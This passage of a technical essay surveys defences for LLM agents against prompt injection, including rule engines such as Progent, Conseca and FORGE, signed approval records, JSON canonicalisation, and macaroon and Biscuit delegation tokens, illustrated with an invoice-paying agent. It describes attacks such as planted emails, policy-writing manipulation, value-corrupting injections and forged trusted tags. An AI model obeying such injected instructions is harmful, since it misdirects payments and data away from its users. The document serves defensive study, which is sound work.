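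FORGE's rules can also refer to provenance. The system records each message, tool call and result in a graph, with an arrow from each event to any later event it may have influenced. Developers write the rules in Datalog, a logic language that originated in database research. A Datalog rule similar to rule 1 might look like this:

```
Tainted(e) :- FromEmail(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
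Deny(a)    :- Payment(a), Account(a, v), Tainted(v), not FromRegister(v).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". The first line marks anything from an email as tainted. The second does the same for anything that depends on a tainted item, directly or indirectly. The third denies a payment if its account number is tainted and did not come from the register.

The exception for the register provides the endorsement the lookup needs. This version is slightly more permissive than rule 1 because it accepts an account number the user typed.

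Datalog evaluation always finishes and gives a single answer, which matters when a payment has to wait for the check. In the airline test, the median decision took less than a millisecond.

The graph has to include every relevant influence because a missing arrow can hide an attacker's part in a payment, while an extra one may cause a needless refusal. Like FIDES, FORGE assumes that each message depends on everything the model had read.

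Palumbo and colleagues used FORGE to compare two policies on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The first, the basic FIDES policy, refuses consequential calls once untrusted text has entered the conversation. The second judges each call separately, checking whether the user requested the action and whether its target came from an acceptable source. In all the runs below, the software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

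| Policy | Attack success | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| FIDES policy | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| Separate check of each call | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The more precise policy let the agent complete nearly twice as many tasks with about the same security. Some of the remaining attacks counted as successes only because the agent attempted a call, even though FORGE blocked it. The others affected the agent's written reply, which FORGE did not check in this test.

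### Who writes the rules?

Most of the invoice policy applies to every payment run, so the company can write those rules once and have someone review them. But Rule 2 comes from Monday's request and will be wrong next week. If the user asks tomorrow for a list of unpaid bills, the agent should have no permission to pay anything.

An agent that only pays invoices could fill in the dates with ordinary code. A general office assistant would need new rules for almost every request, which is too many to write by hand, so some designers have a language model write a policy for each task.

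*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system in which a model writes the rules for each user request. Before the agent starts, the model reads the request, the tools' documentation and information the developer has chosen to trust, such as a list of email addresses. It writes conditions on each tool's arguments, with a reason for each decision. Ordinary code enforces the conditions. Like Progent, Conseca checks only the call and its arguments. The model that writes the rules never reads incoming email, so an injection there can't change them.

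Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 office tasks. On average, the agent completed 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that banned only deletion, and none with a fixed policy that banned all changes.

They then planted an email asking the agent to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee. With no policy, the agent did so even when the user had only asked it to categorise emails. Conseca permitted the forwarding only when the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. A fixed policy can't allow an action for requests where it is appropriate and block it for requests where it is harmful. However, a single planted email is a very limited test of security.

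A model that hasn't read the inbox also can't predict everything the agent will need. If the user asks the agent to do the tasks in a manager's email, Conseca's model has to guess what those tasks are.

Progent addresses this by revising the policy during the task. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list that Alice emailed. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list turns out to require reading other emails and posting a summary on Slack, so a language model proposes a policy that permits both. When the agent later learns that the user's Slack name is `alice`, the model proposes limiting posts to that name.

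The danger is that the model now reads untrusted text before it writes rules. Progent first has it decide whether a tool call could justify a change, without showing it the result of the call. If the answer is yes, the model sees the result and proposes a new policy. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, then compares the two policies. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, Progent applies the new policy P′ automatically only when

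A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

The new policy must not allow any call that the old one refused. Limiting Slack posts to `alice` meets this condition. Adding a tool or replacing one permitted recipient with another violates it, so a person must approve such changes or a setting chosen in advance must allow them. If an injected email leads the model to permit forwarding the inbox to a stranger, the solver will detect the new permission however the email is worded.

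This doesn't make every automatic change harmless. Suppose the first policy allows payments to any account because the request didn't name one. A hostile invoice could cause the model to allow payments only to the thief's account. The solver would accept this change because it reduces permissions, since the old policy already allowed payments to the thief. The new policy would also block payments to the real suppliers. Progent's guarantee is therefore weak if the last policy someone approved was too broad.

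### Tests of Progent

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, and Narisetty and colleagues repeated part of that test with a much weaker model. Three other studies made the conditions harder. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used tasks that force an agent to change its plan. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used software that improves its own attacks. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) used attacks meant to corrupt a value in the user's task instead of giving the agent a new task.

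| Study | Agent's model | Attack success, without → with Progent | Tasks completed, without → with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | about the same |
| Narisetty and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8% → 4.2% | 45.2% → 27.1% |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o | 37.8% → 1.7% | 53.3% → 6.7% |
| Ma and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% → 7.7% | at most 7 points lower |
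| Zhang and colleagues | average of five | 17.0% → 15.4% | 95.3% → 74.9% |

Narisetty and colleagues measured completed tasks while the agent was under attack. The other figures for completed tasks come from runs without an attack.

In Shi and colleagues' main test, GPT-4o both ran the agent and wrote the rules, and the software approved every new permission automatically. This simulated a careless user, but it meant the solver never prevented a change. The 1.0% therefore reflects how well GPT-4o's rules worked against AgentDojo's fixed attacks. When the first policy stayed in force throughout the task, attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time. When a person reviewed the first policy and every new permission, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of the proposed changes needed such a review.

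Narisetty and colleagues' reproduction used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, for both jobs. They ran the first eight tasks in each of three AgentDojo categories three times. Progent cut attack success to about a sixth, but the agent completed far fewer tasks and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

The researchers also wrote an attack aimed at the model that writes the rules. To try to get the model to permit a malicious action, the attack described the action as a routine step that was already approved. It succeeded 2.6% of the time, less often than the standard attack.

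This is weak evidence that Progent can resist an attacker who knows how it works. The gentler wording may have made the agent less likely to act, so the low rate could reflect a poor attack. The researchers tried only one hand-written template, did not use software to optimise it, and did not design an attack that stayed within the permitted tools. The small model is also a poor stand-in for a commercial agent. In the office category, it followed none of the injections even without a defence, so a third of the test provided no evidence about Progent's security. A stronger model might carry out injections more reliably, but it might also write better rules.

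AutoDojo partly fills this gap. A language model rewrote each injection over six rounds, given only how often the previous versions had succeeded. Against PIGuard, a classifier that had blocked all of AgentDojo's standard attacks on GPT-4o-mini, the new injections succeeded 28.0% of the time. Against Progent they succeeded 7.7% of the time, so its rules were harder to get past. But the attacking model wasn't told which defence it faced, and an attacker with that information might succeed more often.

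AgentDyn reveals a different weakness. All 60 of its tasks require the agent to change its plan after it starts, while only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 do. AgentDyn's tasks also require the agent to follow a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a website's notice to log in before checking out. The agent chooses from about 33 tools, compared with 20 in AgentDojo, and a typical task takes seven steps.

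Under these conditions, the completion rate of Progent's agents fell from 51.7% to 25.0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 60.0% to 13.3% with Claude Sonnet 3.5. CaMeL, which fixes its plan in advance, completed no tasks with any model. Li and colleagues found that the model writing Progent's rules often assigned the wrong permissions when there were many tools, and these errors accumulated until the policy blocked almost everything useful. This makes Progent's low attack success rate less impressive, since an agent that can hardly act has few opportunities to do harm.

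Newer models would probably write better rules than the ones in that table. The researchers also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, so nobody could correct a mistaken refusal. The result is a serious problem for a general assistant, but it matters less for the invoice agent, which has few tools and needs only a short policy that a person can write.

Zhang and colleagues' attacks got past Progent because they used tools that the task needed. In one case, the user asks the agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and base the refund on the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99, but the buyer's evidence gives the correct refund as $1,074.99. A policy has to allow refunds for this task, so it will also allow the wrong refund unless it limits the amount correctly. In a closer analysis of two models, Progent blocked only 5.8% and 7.8% of the calls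 that contained an attacker's value.

CaMeL reduced the success rate of these attacks to 1.3% with policies that required values such as amounts to come from trusted fields, but its agents completed only 13.3% of the tasks. For a single kind of refund, a developer could write a rule that compares the amount with the order record, much as rule 1 checks the account number against the register. The invoice policy has no such rule for amounts because the company's register doesn't contain them.

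### Errors in written rules

A rule engine applies its rules reliably even when they are wrong. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another rule-based system for agents, notes that a missing exception or an incomplete fact about a tool can also produce a wrong decision.

One common error is a missing condition. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), a language model translated plain-language rules into Rego, a policy language, in a single attempt. It omitted the ownership condition from 60% of the policies that depended on ownership, and the status condition from 44% of those that depended on an item's status. The resulting rules were valid Rego, so a syntax check would not have found the problem. In the invoice policy, the same error could turn "pay registered suppliers whose invoices are due this week" into "pay registered suppliers".

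The model also got 62.5% of the prohibitions wrong. In some cases it set the default to deny but wrote no rule against the prohibited action. A default applies only when no other rule does, so a broad permission elsewhere in the policy would override it.

A condition can also be present but too broad. Tsai and Bagdasarian print a policy that Conseca's model wrote when Alice asked the agent to answer urgent work emails. The recipient pattern matches `@work.com` anywhere in the address, so it would accept `bob@work.com.attacker.example`. The policy's explanation describes a stricter rule, under which the recipient must be on the list of work addresses. A reviewer who read only the explanation would approve the policy without noticing the difference. The policy also requires "urgent" in the subject line, so the agent couldn't send a reply titled "Server down".

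Rules from different authors can conflict. Progent lets an organisation set general rules, which it checks before the rules for a particular task. If a general rule allows a call, Progent skips the task's rules. Suppose the company makes rule 4 a general permission to pay the three suppliers, and a model writes rule 2 for Monday's request. The agent could then pay an invoice due in January, because Progent would allow the payment without checking the date. A company using Progent should therefore put prohibitions in the general policy and leave most permissions to the task. *Trident* (2026) avoids the problem by requiring a call to pass every layer of policy unless the user has explicitly allowed it.

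*Trident* also gives the rule-writing model less freedom. People prepare a library of templates, including one for payments, and the model selects from them before the agent reads any data. The system fills in details such as the payee later, because they may appear only in an email. The model can lower a template's payment cap if the user's request mentions an amount, but it can't raise the cap or write a new template. This seems to suit the invoice agent, whose requests will differ mostly in their dates and amounts.

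*ActGov* (2026) lets a model draft new rules from tool descriptions, records of ordinary tasks, and attacks that earlier rules failed to stop. A solver then formally checks the draft by searching for any case in which it would violate a stated security requirement. The system deploys the rules only if no such case exists and an administrator has confirmed them.

The company could check its invoice policy in the same way, by having a solver search for a payment above €5,000 that the engine would allow without asking for approval. This would find mistakes that a reviewer had missed, but only where they broke a requirement that someone had written down. If nobody had required a limit on the number of payments per week, the solver would not flag a policy without one.

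## What does a signature prove about a field, and what does it leave unproved?

At ten o'clock, the rule engine allows the payment of €1,240.00 to Alder Paper. The controller puts the approved payment in a queue, and a separate program, the payment tool, collects it at noon and calls the bank. In between, another program could change the amount, duplicate the payment or insert one that the rule engine never checked. The payment tool can detect a changed amount or an inserted payment if the controller attaches to the approval a value that only the holder of a secret key can compute. To detect a duplicate, the tool also has to keep a record of the approvals it has already used.

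### Authentication codes and signatures

A message authentication code (MAC) uses one secret key, which the controller and the payment tool share. The controller puts the key k and the message m, here the bytes of the approved payment, into a function that returns a short tag:

t = MAC(k, m).

The payment tool repeats the calculation on the bytes it receives and compares the result with the tag. Changing one digit of the amount gives a completely different tag, which nobody can work out without the key.

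A public-key signature uses two keys. The controller signs with a private key that it never shares, and the payment tool verifies with a public key that anyone may know:

σ = Sign(private key, m)
Verify(public key, m, σ) = true or false.

With a MAC, the payment tool could have made the tag itself. An intruder who steals the tool's key can forge approvals, and an auditor can't tell later which of the two programs approved a payment. A tool that holds only a public key can't create signatures, so neither problem arises. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) used software that proves properties of security protocols to analyse a design for approving agent actions. When a MAC replaced the signature, the design lost only the ability to prove an approval to a third party. A company that runs both programs can reasonably use a MAC. If an outside firm runs the payment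 tool, a signature is better because it can settle a dispute about who approved what.

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes at some point. The table separates this from other things a company might want to know about the payment.

| Property | Meaning for the invoice | Does a valid signature establish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | the controller approved the payment | yes, if only the controller can use the key |
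| Integrity | the payment is the one the controller approved | yes |
| Freshness | the approval is recent and unused | only with an expiry and a one-time number, which the tool must check |
| Permission | the controller may approve such payments | only if the tool has a rule saying so |
| Truth | the company owes Alder Paper €1,240 | no |

The payment tool also needs to get the public key from a trusted source. In one attack that Kodathala and colleagues describe, the attacker registers a key for a user who doesn't have one yet, then approves payments in that user's name.

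### The signed payment

Once the payment has passed every check, the controller signs a record like this:

```
{
  "type": "payment-approval",
  "task": "pay-invoices-2026-12-07",
  "tool": "bank-pay-v3",
  "action": "pay",
  "supplier": "Alder Paper",
  "account": "DE89370400440532013000",
  "amount_cents": 124000,
  "currency": "EUR",
  "memo": "Invoice 2047",
  "policy": "payments-12",
  "expires": "2026-12-07T13:00:00Z",
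  "nonce": "9f2c41d07ab35e8866d1c0f3a27be415"
}
```

The nonce is a random number that the controller uses only once. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a similar record for agent actions in general, containing a hash of the action, a policy reference, a nonce, an intended recipient and a validity period. The proposal is a single-author draft and has not been adopted as a standard.

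The payment tool handles the record in four steps:

1. Parse it strictly, check its fields and verify the signature.
2. Check that it names this tool and the current policy, and that it hasn't expired.
3. Look for the nonce in a log of used ones, refuse the payment if it is there, and otherwise add it.
4. Call the bank with the values in the record.

Suppose an attacker with access to the queue changes 124000 to 490000. The new amount is still below the €5,000 cap, so repeating the rule check might not catch it, but the signature no longer matches.

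Many agent frameworks lack this protection. Kodathala and colleagues checked whether eight approval mechanisms tied an approval to the exact arguments. Three did so fully, one did so partly, and four let someone change the arguments after approval. LangGraph and Agno, for example, executed whatever arguments were in the saved state when the agent resumed. Banks in the European Union already face a stricter rule for remote payments. They must link the approval code to the amount and the payee, and a change to either must invalidate the code.

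The signature doesn't stop a replay, in which an attacker copies the whole record and submits it again, because the copy's signature is also valid. The nonce log stops replays, but it has to survive a restart, or old records would work again. The system in *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) therefore writes each nonce to disk before accepting a request. In five of the mechanisms that Kodathala and colleagues audited, an approved action ran twice if someone restored an earlier saved state, because the framework kept its record of used approvals in that state.

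The payment tool should log the nonce before it calls the bank. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system for checking tool calls, also records a call before running it, so that the agent can't repeat the call while its outcome is unknown. If the connection to the bank fails partway through, the tool may be unable to determine whether the money has moved. Because the nonce is already in the log, the tool can't retry by itself, and a person has to check the account. This is inconvenient, but logging the nonce after the call would risk paying Alder Paper twice.

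The signature also stops a call that skips the controller. If an injection takes over another part of the agent that can write to the queue, that part still can't sign a payment. This works only if no other program has the bank login.

### What can change after the controller signs

A signed record can stay the same while something it refers to changes. Commey describes attacks like this on coding agents. A user approves a change to a file, but the file name they see belongs to a link, and the attacker points the link at another file before the agent acts. Commey's system finds the actual file first and ties the approval to it.

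The invoice agent would have the same problem if the record named only Alder Paper and the payment tool looked up the account later, because someone could change the register after the controller signed. The controller should look up the account before it signs and put the account number in the record.

The tool can also change. If a new version of `bank-pay` expects euros instead of cents, the unchanged number 124000 becomes a payment of €124,000. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) proposes signed credentials that include a hash of the tool's description, the version of the tool catalogue and an expiry time. The agent's host keeps the credential that belongs to the description the model saw, so a call based on an old description can't use a newer credential. In the invoice record, the version in the tool's name serves the same purpose as long as developers change it whenever the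 meaning changes.

The facts behind the decision can also change. If another Alder Paper invoice arrives at eleven, the company's rules require the controller to hold both invoices for a person to review, but the payment approved at ten is already in the queue. *LEANGUARD* ties a user's confirmation to a revision number for the data behind the decision. The invoice record could include such a number for Alder Paper's account and invoices, and the payment tool would refuse the record if the number had changed. A revision number for the whole inbox would work poorly because any new email, even a newsletter, would change it and cause the tool to refuse every pending payment.

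### A fixed encoding

A signature covers bytes, but the same JSON data can be written as different bytes. Programs may order the fields differently, add spaces or write 1240 as 1240.0. If the controller signs one form and the payment tool rebuilds another, the signature fails verification even though the data is the same.

Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, define a single form for signing. The document, also known as RFC 8785, is an informational specification, not an official internet standard. Its main rules are:

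- Sort the field names, including those in nested objects, but keep arrays in their original order.
- Remove the spaces and line breaks between elements.
- Write numbers and escape special characters in the way JavaScript does.
- Encode the result as UTF-8.
- Reject repeated names, invalid Unicode and values such as NaN.

The invoice record then begins `{"account":"DE89370400440532013000","action":"pay","amount_cents":124000,` regardless of the order in which the controller stored the fields. The specification does not normalise accented letters, so the two ways of encoding é give different bytes. The validator therefore has to normalise the text before the controller signs it, and no program may normalise it again afterwards.

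Dates and decimals need particular care. In an example from Rundgren and colleagues, a parser turns a time string into a date object and writes it back with `.000` added for milliseconds. If that happened to the expiry in the invoice record, verification would fail even though the time was the same. They recommend keeping such values as strings until after verification, along with any numbers that ordinary JSON numbers can't represent reliably, including decimal amounts of money. Storing money as whole cents avoids the problem for any amount this company will pay.

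Kodathala and colleagues found that a Microsoft toolkit wrote decimals in Python's format, so three of five sample numbers would have produced a different hash in a verifier written in another language. The mistake was fairly harmless because it made the system reject valid approvals.

A home-made encoding can fail more dangerously, by making one signature valid for two different sets of values. If a developer simply joins the values together, an amount of 1240 and an invoice number of 2047 become 12402047, and so do an amount of 12402 and an invoice number of 047. Named JSON fields keep the values apart. To avoid rebuilding the bytes, a developer can sign the exact bytes that the controller sends and have the payment tool verify them before using the values. With any method, the signed bytes must include every value the payment tool uses.

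### Who can get something signed?

An attacker doesn't need to steal the private key if the controller will sign whatever the attacker wants. Suppose a developer gives the quarantined model a function that signs its output, to show that a handoff came from that model. An injection can make the model write a complete payment approval and call the function. The payment tool would receive a record with the attacker's account number and a valid signature.

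The quarantined model must have no way to request a signature. Only the code that runs after the rule engine should be able to use the key, and it should build the record itself from the values the engine checked. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) applies the same separation to records of past tool calls. The software that runs the tools computes an authentication code over each call and its result. The language model has no access to the key, so it can't forge a receipt for a call that never happened.

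The controller may also sign records for other purposes, such as protecting its logs. It should use a different key for each purpose, or at least include a type in every signed record, as the invoice record does. Otherwise, if a signed log entry says that someone requested a payment, the payment tool might accept that entry as approval to make the payment.

Some designs give a signing key to an agent that an attacker may control. Commey, for example, gives every coding agent its own private key and assumes the attacker controls everything inside the agent. The signature shows only which agent sent a request. A separate program, the broker, still decides whether to carry it out, so an attacker who controls the agent can send requests in its name but can't approve them.

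### A correctly signed false amount

Suppose someone takes over Alder Paper's mailbox and sends the invoice for €4,240 instead of €1,240. The quarantined model correctly extracts 424000 cents. The amount is well formed and below the cap, the supplier is registered and the invoice is due this week, so the validator and the rule engine let the payment through. The controller signs it, the payment tool verifies the signature, and the bank sends Alder Paper €3,000 too much. Every component worked correctly, but none of them checked the invoice against what the company had ordered.

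A signature from Alder Paper on the invoice would help only a little. It would stop strangers from sending invoices in the supplier's name unless they could use its key, but the supplier could still sign a wrong amount by mistake or on purpose. The controller would still need a purchase order or similar record to catch the wrong amount.

The same problem affects the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a Google system that lets shopping agents pay through signed records called mandates. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) explains that a purchase mandate and its payment mandate contain the same hash of the merchant's signed checkout, so nobody can apply the payment to a different checkout. But the signatures protect the transaction only after signing, and the mandates don't cover the product descriptions, tool results and messages from other agents that can influence the purchase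 before then.

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, tested what a dishonest merchant could do with product descriptions. On small Gemini models, one attack made the agent fetch another user's payment details 90% of the time, and a second made it build a cart that didn't match what the user had been shown 56% of the time. Ordinary code can catch both by comparing the request with the user's session and the cart with the listing. In the third attack, a false claim about stock or about how products were related led the agent to buy a more expensive item 73.3% of the time. The cart matched the listing, so it contained no evidence of the deception. The best defence Louck and colleagues found was to ask the user about spending that the original request hadn't authorised.

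A person's signature doesn't prove that they saw what they signed. In Kodathala and colleagues' design, the user's phone signs a hash of the action but doesn't display the action, so the user depends on the web page that describes it. The researchers tested how such descriptions affected 15 language models acting as approvers. In one case, an agent that was supposed to email a report to the user's boss added a hidden copy to a stranger. All 15 models approved the email when they read the agent's own description, which left out the copy, and all 15 refused it when they read a description that software had generated from the actual call. Across 23 such attacks, the software-generated descriptions raised the share refused from 30% to 98%. The results don't show how people would do, but a person who reads the agent's description has no more chance of noticing the copy than the models had.

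### When a signature adds nothing

If the rule engine and the code that calls the bank run in the same process, signing the approval that passes between them is pointless. The approval is an object in memory, and an attacker who could change it could probably also read the key or skip the verification.

The program still has to ensure that it executes the approved call, and only once. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent permissions, offers single-use permits for this. Each permit contains the operation and its exact arguments, and the software uses up the permit before calling the tool. The paper calls this description of the call a "signature", but it involves only a comparison, not cryptography.

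Experiments by Kodathala and colleagues suggest that this comparison provides most of the protection. They ran 27,108 scripted trials with different kinds of approval. Changing a call after approval and reusing an old approval both succeeded every time when the approval wasn't tied to the exact call, and never when it was. But their full design, with a signature from the user's phone, did no better than an unsigned confirmation on the agent's own computer in 137 of 140 comparisons. The other three differed because only the full design let users approve similar actions in advance. None of the simulated attackers tampered with the computer's display, which a separate phone should help protect against.

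A system that runs on one computer may still need signatures if it runs in more than one process. Commey points out that any program the user runs can connect to the broker on the same machine, so the broker needs signatures to tell the agents apart. The invoice agent needs a signature because its approvals wait in a queue that other programs may be able to change. It wouldn't need one if the controller called the bank directly at ten o'clock.

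Signing rarely takes enough computation to be a reason to avoid it. In Kodathala and colleagues' system, verifying an approval took about 3.4 milliseconds. The greater burden is that someone has to store the keys safely, replace them regularly and revoke them after a theft.

### Signing text that a model will read

The payment tool's code makes it reject any unsigned payment. Some researchers have tried putting signatures inside prompts so that a language model can tell its user's instructions from an attacker's, but a model has no comparable code that makes it ignore unsigned text.

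An early proposal, *Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Applications* (2023), put digital signatures on users' questions. Separate software called Shield handled the signatures, because a language model can't sign or verify anything reliably. But the defence still relied on a language model to judge whether an application had changed the meaning of a question.

*Signed-Prompt* (Suo, 2024) uses the word "signature" more loosely. Before a user's request reached the assistant, a copy of ChatGPT-4 replaced the word "delete" with the nonsense word "toeowx". The assistant was supposed to delete files only when it saw the nonsense word. No attack succeeded in tests on either a prompted ChatGPT-4 or a specially trained smaller model, although the smaller model missed up to about a quarter of the legitimate commands in some groups. The simulated attackers sent ordinary delete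 commands and didn't try to discover the nonsense word. That word is a password that isn't tied to a particular file or request, so anyone who learns it can use it to delete anything.

*Prompt Fencing* (Peh, 2025) uses proper cryptography. Each part of a prompt goes inside an XML tag that gives its type (instructions, content or data), its rating (trusted, partially trusted or untrusted) and optionally its source and the time. Software signs a hash of the text and these labels. A gateway verifies every signature before the prompt reaches the model, and rejects the whole prompt if any signature fails. Peh tried one forgery, in which a restaurant review closed its own tag and opened a fake trusted section, and the gateway rejected it.

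In the main test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated restaurants from reviews, half of which ended with a fake note with instructions to give a rating of 100. The attack succeeded in 260 of 300 attempts (86.7%) without fencing and in none of 300 with it. Creating and checking the tags took 0.224 seconds for 100 requests, or about 2 milliseconds each.

The signatures probably had little to do with that improvement. The hostile reviews were inside correctly signed tags marked untrusted, so the gateway let them through as intended. The models ignored the fake notes because Peh had added a prompt warning them never to follow instructions in untrusted sections. The unfenced prompts had neither the tags nor this warning. A test with unsigned tags and the same warning would have shown whether signing made any difference.

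The attacks were also chosen in advance, and nobody revised them after they failed. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks nearly always beat Spotlighting, which also relies on the model to respect marks around untrusted text. Peh describes the results as a proof of concept and expects reliable protection to require models trained to respect the tags. Even with that training, protection would depend on the model's behavior.

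Signed tags prevent an attacker from relabelling text as trusted, which could matter if prompts pass through several programs or organisations. If one program assembles the whole prompt, it can prevent this more simply by escaping the angle brackets in untrusted text, so that a review, for example, can't close its own tag.

For the invoice agent, a signed label could accurately mark the memo as untrusted, but the privileged model would still have to read the memo without following any instructions in it. If the model receives an opaque reference instead, it never reads the memo. The signed approval record carries the text to the payment tool, which copies it into the bank transfer without interpreting it.

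## How can signed permissions be narrowed as they are passed on?

The controller's signed approval covers one exact payment, but the controller can't always settle every detail in advance. Suppose Alder Paper takes 2% off invoices paid before one o'clock, and the company leaves the timing to a bookkeeping agent that another firm runs. That agent checks the terms and hands the transfer to a helper agent. Both agents need authority over the company's bank account, but only enough to make one payment of at most €1,240 to Alder Paper.

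Giving them the bank login would let either of them empty the account. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) compares three safer arrangements. The controller could receive every request from the bookkeeping agent and forward the acceptable ones, but then all traffic has to pass through it. It could ask the payment tool to issue a new, weaker permission, but that takes an extra exchange of messages at each handover. Or each holder could restrict the permission it already has and pass on the restricted version without contacting anyone else. Security researchers call this attenuation, and it is safe only if the recipient can't undo the restrictions.

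### A chain of keyed hashes

A macaroon is a permission that anyone who holds a copy can use, like a login cookie. It contains an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and one authentication tag. The tag comes from HMAC, a standard way to build a message authentication code from a hash function.

The payment tool has a secret key K that it shares with nobody. To let the controller use the company's account, it chooses an identifier and computes the tag t₀ = HMAC(K, identifier). Anyone who holds a macaroon can then add a restriction by using the current tag as the key for the next one:

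t₁ = HMAC(t₀, "account = DE89370400440532013000")
t₂ = HMAC(t₁, "amount_cents ≤ 124000")
t₃ = HMAC(t₂, "time < 2026-12-07T13:00:00Z")

The controller adds the account and the amount, and the bookkeeping agent adds the time limit. Each new macaroon lists all the restrictions so far but contains only the latest tag.

| Holder | Restrictions | Tag |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | none | t₀ |
| Bookkeeping agent | account, amount | t₂ |
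| Helper agent | account, amount, time | t₃ |

At ten past twelve, the helper asks the payment tool to send Alder Paper €1,215.20, the discounted price, and attaches its macaroon. The tool starts from K, recomputes the chain over the listed restrictions and compares the result with t₃. It then checks each restriction against the request. All three hold, so it makes the payment.

Suppose an attacker controls the helper and wants to pay more. To delete the amount restriction, the helper would need a new tag, HMAC(t₁, "time < 2026-12-07T13:00:00Z"), which it can't compute without t₁. Working back from t₃ would mean recovering an HMAC key from its output, which nobody knows how to do. The helper can add "amount_cents ≤ 900000", but the lower limit still applies. Birgisson and colleagues derive the security of the chain from standard properties of HMAC, and *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon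 Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) gives formal definitions and a fuller analysis.

A restriction can also require approval from someone else. For an invoice above €5,000, the controller could require the accountant's approval. The controller creates a new key and puts two encrypted copies of it in the macaroon, one for the approval service and one for the payment tool. After the accountant agrees, the approval service uses the key to make a second macaroon, perhaps valid for only a few minutes, and the helper submits both macaroons. The payment tool can verify the approval even if it has never dealt with the approval service before.

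Anyone who can verify a macaroon can also forge one, which is the main drawback of all MACs. The payment tool therefore can't safely let the bookkeeping firm check the permission before starting work.

### Biscuit and public keys

Biscuit, an open-source token format that borrows from macaroons, replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures. A token is a chain of blocks. The issuer signs the first block with its root private key, and the signature also covers the public key of a new key pair. The holder uses the matching private key to sign the next block, which names another new public key, and so on:

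σ₀ = Sign(root key, block₀ ‖ public key₁)
σ₁ = Sign(private key₁, block₁ ‖ public key₂)

The symbol ‖ means the software joins the values. The next holder receives private key₂ and can add a block. Removing block₁ and continuing from block₀ would require private key₁, which stayed with the previous holder. Anyone who knows the root public key, including the bookkeeping firm, can verify the whole chain.

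Later blocks contain checks in a version of Datalog, the logic language that FORGE also uses. The controller's limit might read:

```
check if account("DE89370400440532013000"), amount($a), $a <= 124000;
```

Every check has to succeed. Biscuit evaluates rights from the first block without letting later blocks add to them.

Software that uses the format can still let a block widen a permission. According to ArdurAI's *ADR 017 Biscuit attenuation narrowing semantics*, a design note for one agent project, this could happen silently, with every signature valid, because the project's own code let later entries replace earlier ones. The fix was to make the verifier compare each block with the earlier ones and reject any that widened the permission.

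Biscuit also lets an outside party add a signed block, much as the approval service does for a macaroon. Miggo's *CVE-2024-41949* describes a flaw in this feature. A malicious holder could use a forged request to trick the outside party into signing rules that trusted the wrong key.

Macaroons originally took much less time to compute than tokens with public-key signatures. On a 2.33 GHz server, Birgisson and colleagues measured 2.8 microseconds for an HMAC and 458 for an RSA signature, a common public-key type. Biscuit uses faster signatures, and the difference now hardly matters to an agent. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes a delegation system for agents built on Biscuit. Checking a chain with five handovers took less than a millisecond, and each handover added 340–380 bytes. In a test with two calls to Gemini 2.5 Flash, creating, extending and verifying the token took 0.086% of the total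 time.

In Prakash's system, the first block of a token sets the permitted tools, a budget, an expiry time and a maximum number of handovers. Each later block names the agent that receives the permission and must give a reason for the handover. A test used only six scripted attacks, such as presenting an expired token, and repeated each 100 times. The system rejected all 600 attempts, while an ordinary signed token rejected 400. The ordinary token failed on two of the six attacks because it had no limit on handovers and no field for a reason. A hostile agent could still pass the reason check by writing a false reason.

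### Authenticated prompts

Macaroons and Biscuit tokens restrict the requests made to a tool. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) applies attenuation to the instructions that agents write for themselves and one another. For example, when a user asks an agent to pay this week's invoices, the system signs the request together with a policy, and the signed request is the root prompt. If the agent then writes a narrower instruction, such as "pay invoice 2047", the system signs this derived prompt too. Every derived prompt includes the text, identifier and signature of its parent and of the root. It leaves out the prompts in between, so it doesn't get longer as the chain grows.

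A policy consists of a set A of allowed resources, a set D of denied ones, and constraints C, such as a spending limit. A derived prompt's policy combines the parent's policy with those of the tool and the organisation. The system takes the intersection of the allowed sets, the union of the denied sets and the strictest constraints. For the invoice agent, this could give the following result.

| Policy | Allowed | Denied | Limit |
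|---|---|---|---|
| Root prompt | inbox, register, payments | register changes | €5,000 |
| Payment tool | payments, balance enquiries | none | €10,000 |
| Company | inbox, register, payments, balance enquiries | password changes | €5,000 |
| Derived prompt | payments | register changes, password changes | €5,000 |

Before a tool runs, ordinary code verifies the caller's signature and refuses the call if the resource is in the denied set or missing from the allowed set.

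Rajagopalan and Rao also protect the agent's stored history, which they call its context. After each tool call, the system computes a new hash from the old one:

Hₙ₊₁ = SHA-256(Hₙ ‖ signature on the call ‖ result).

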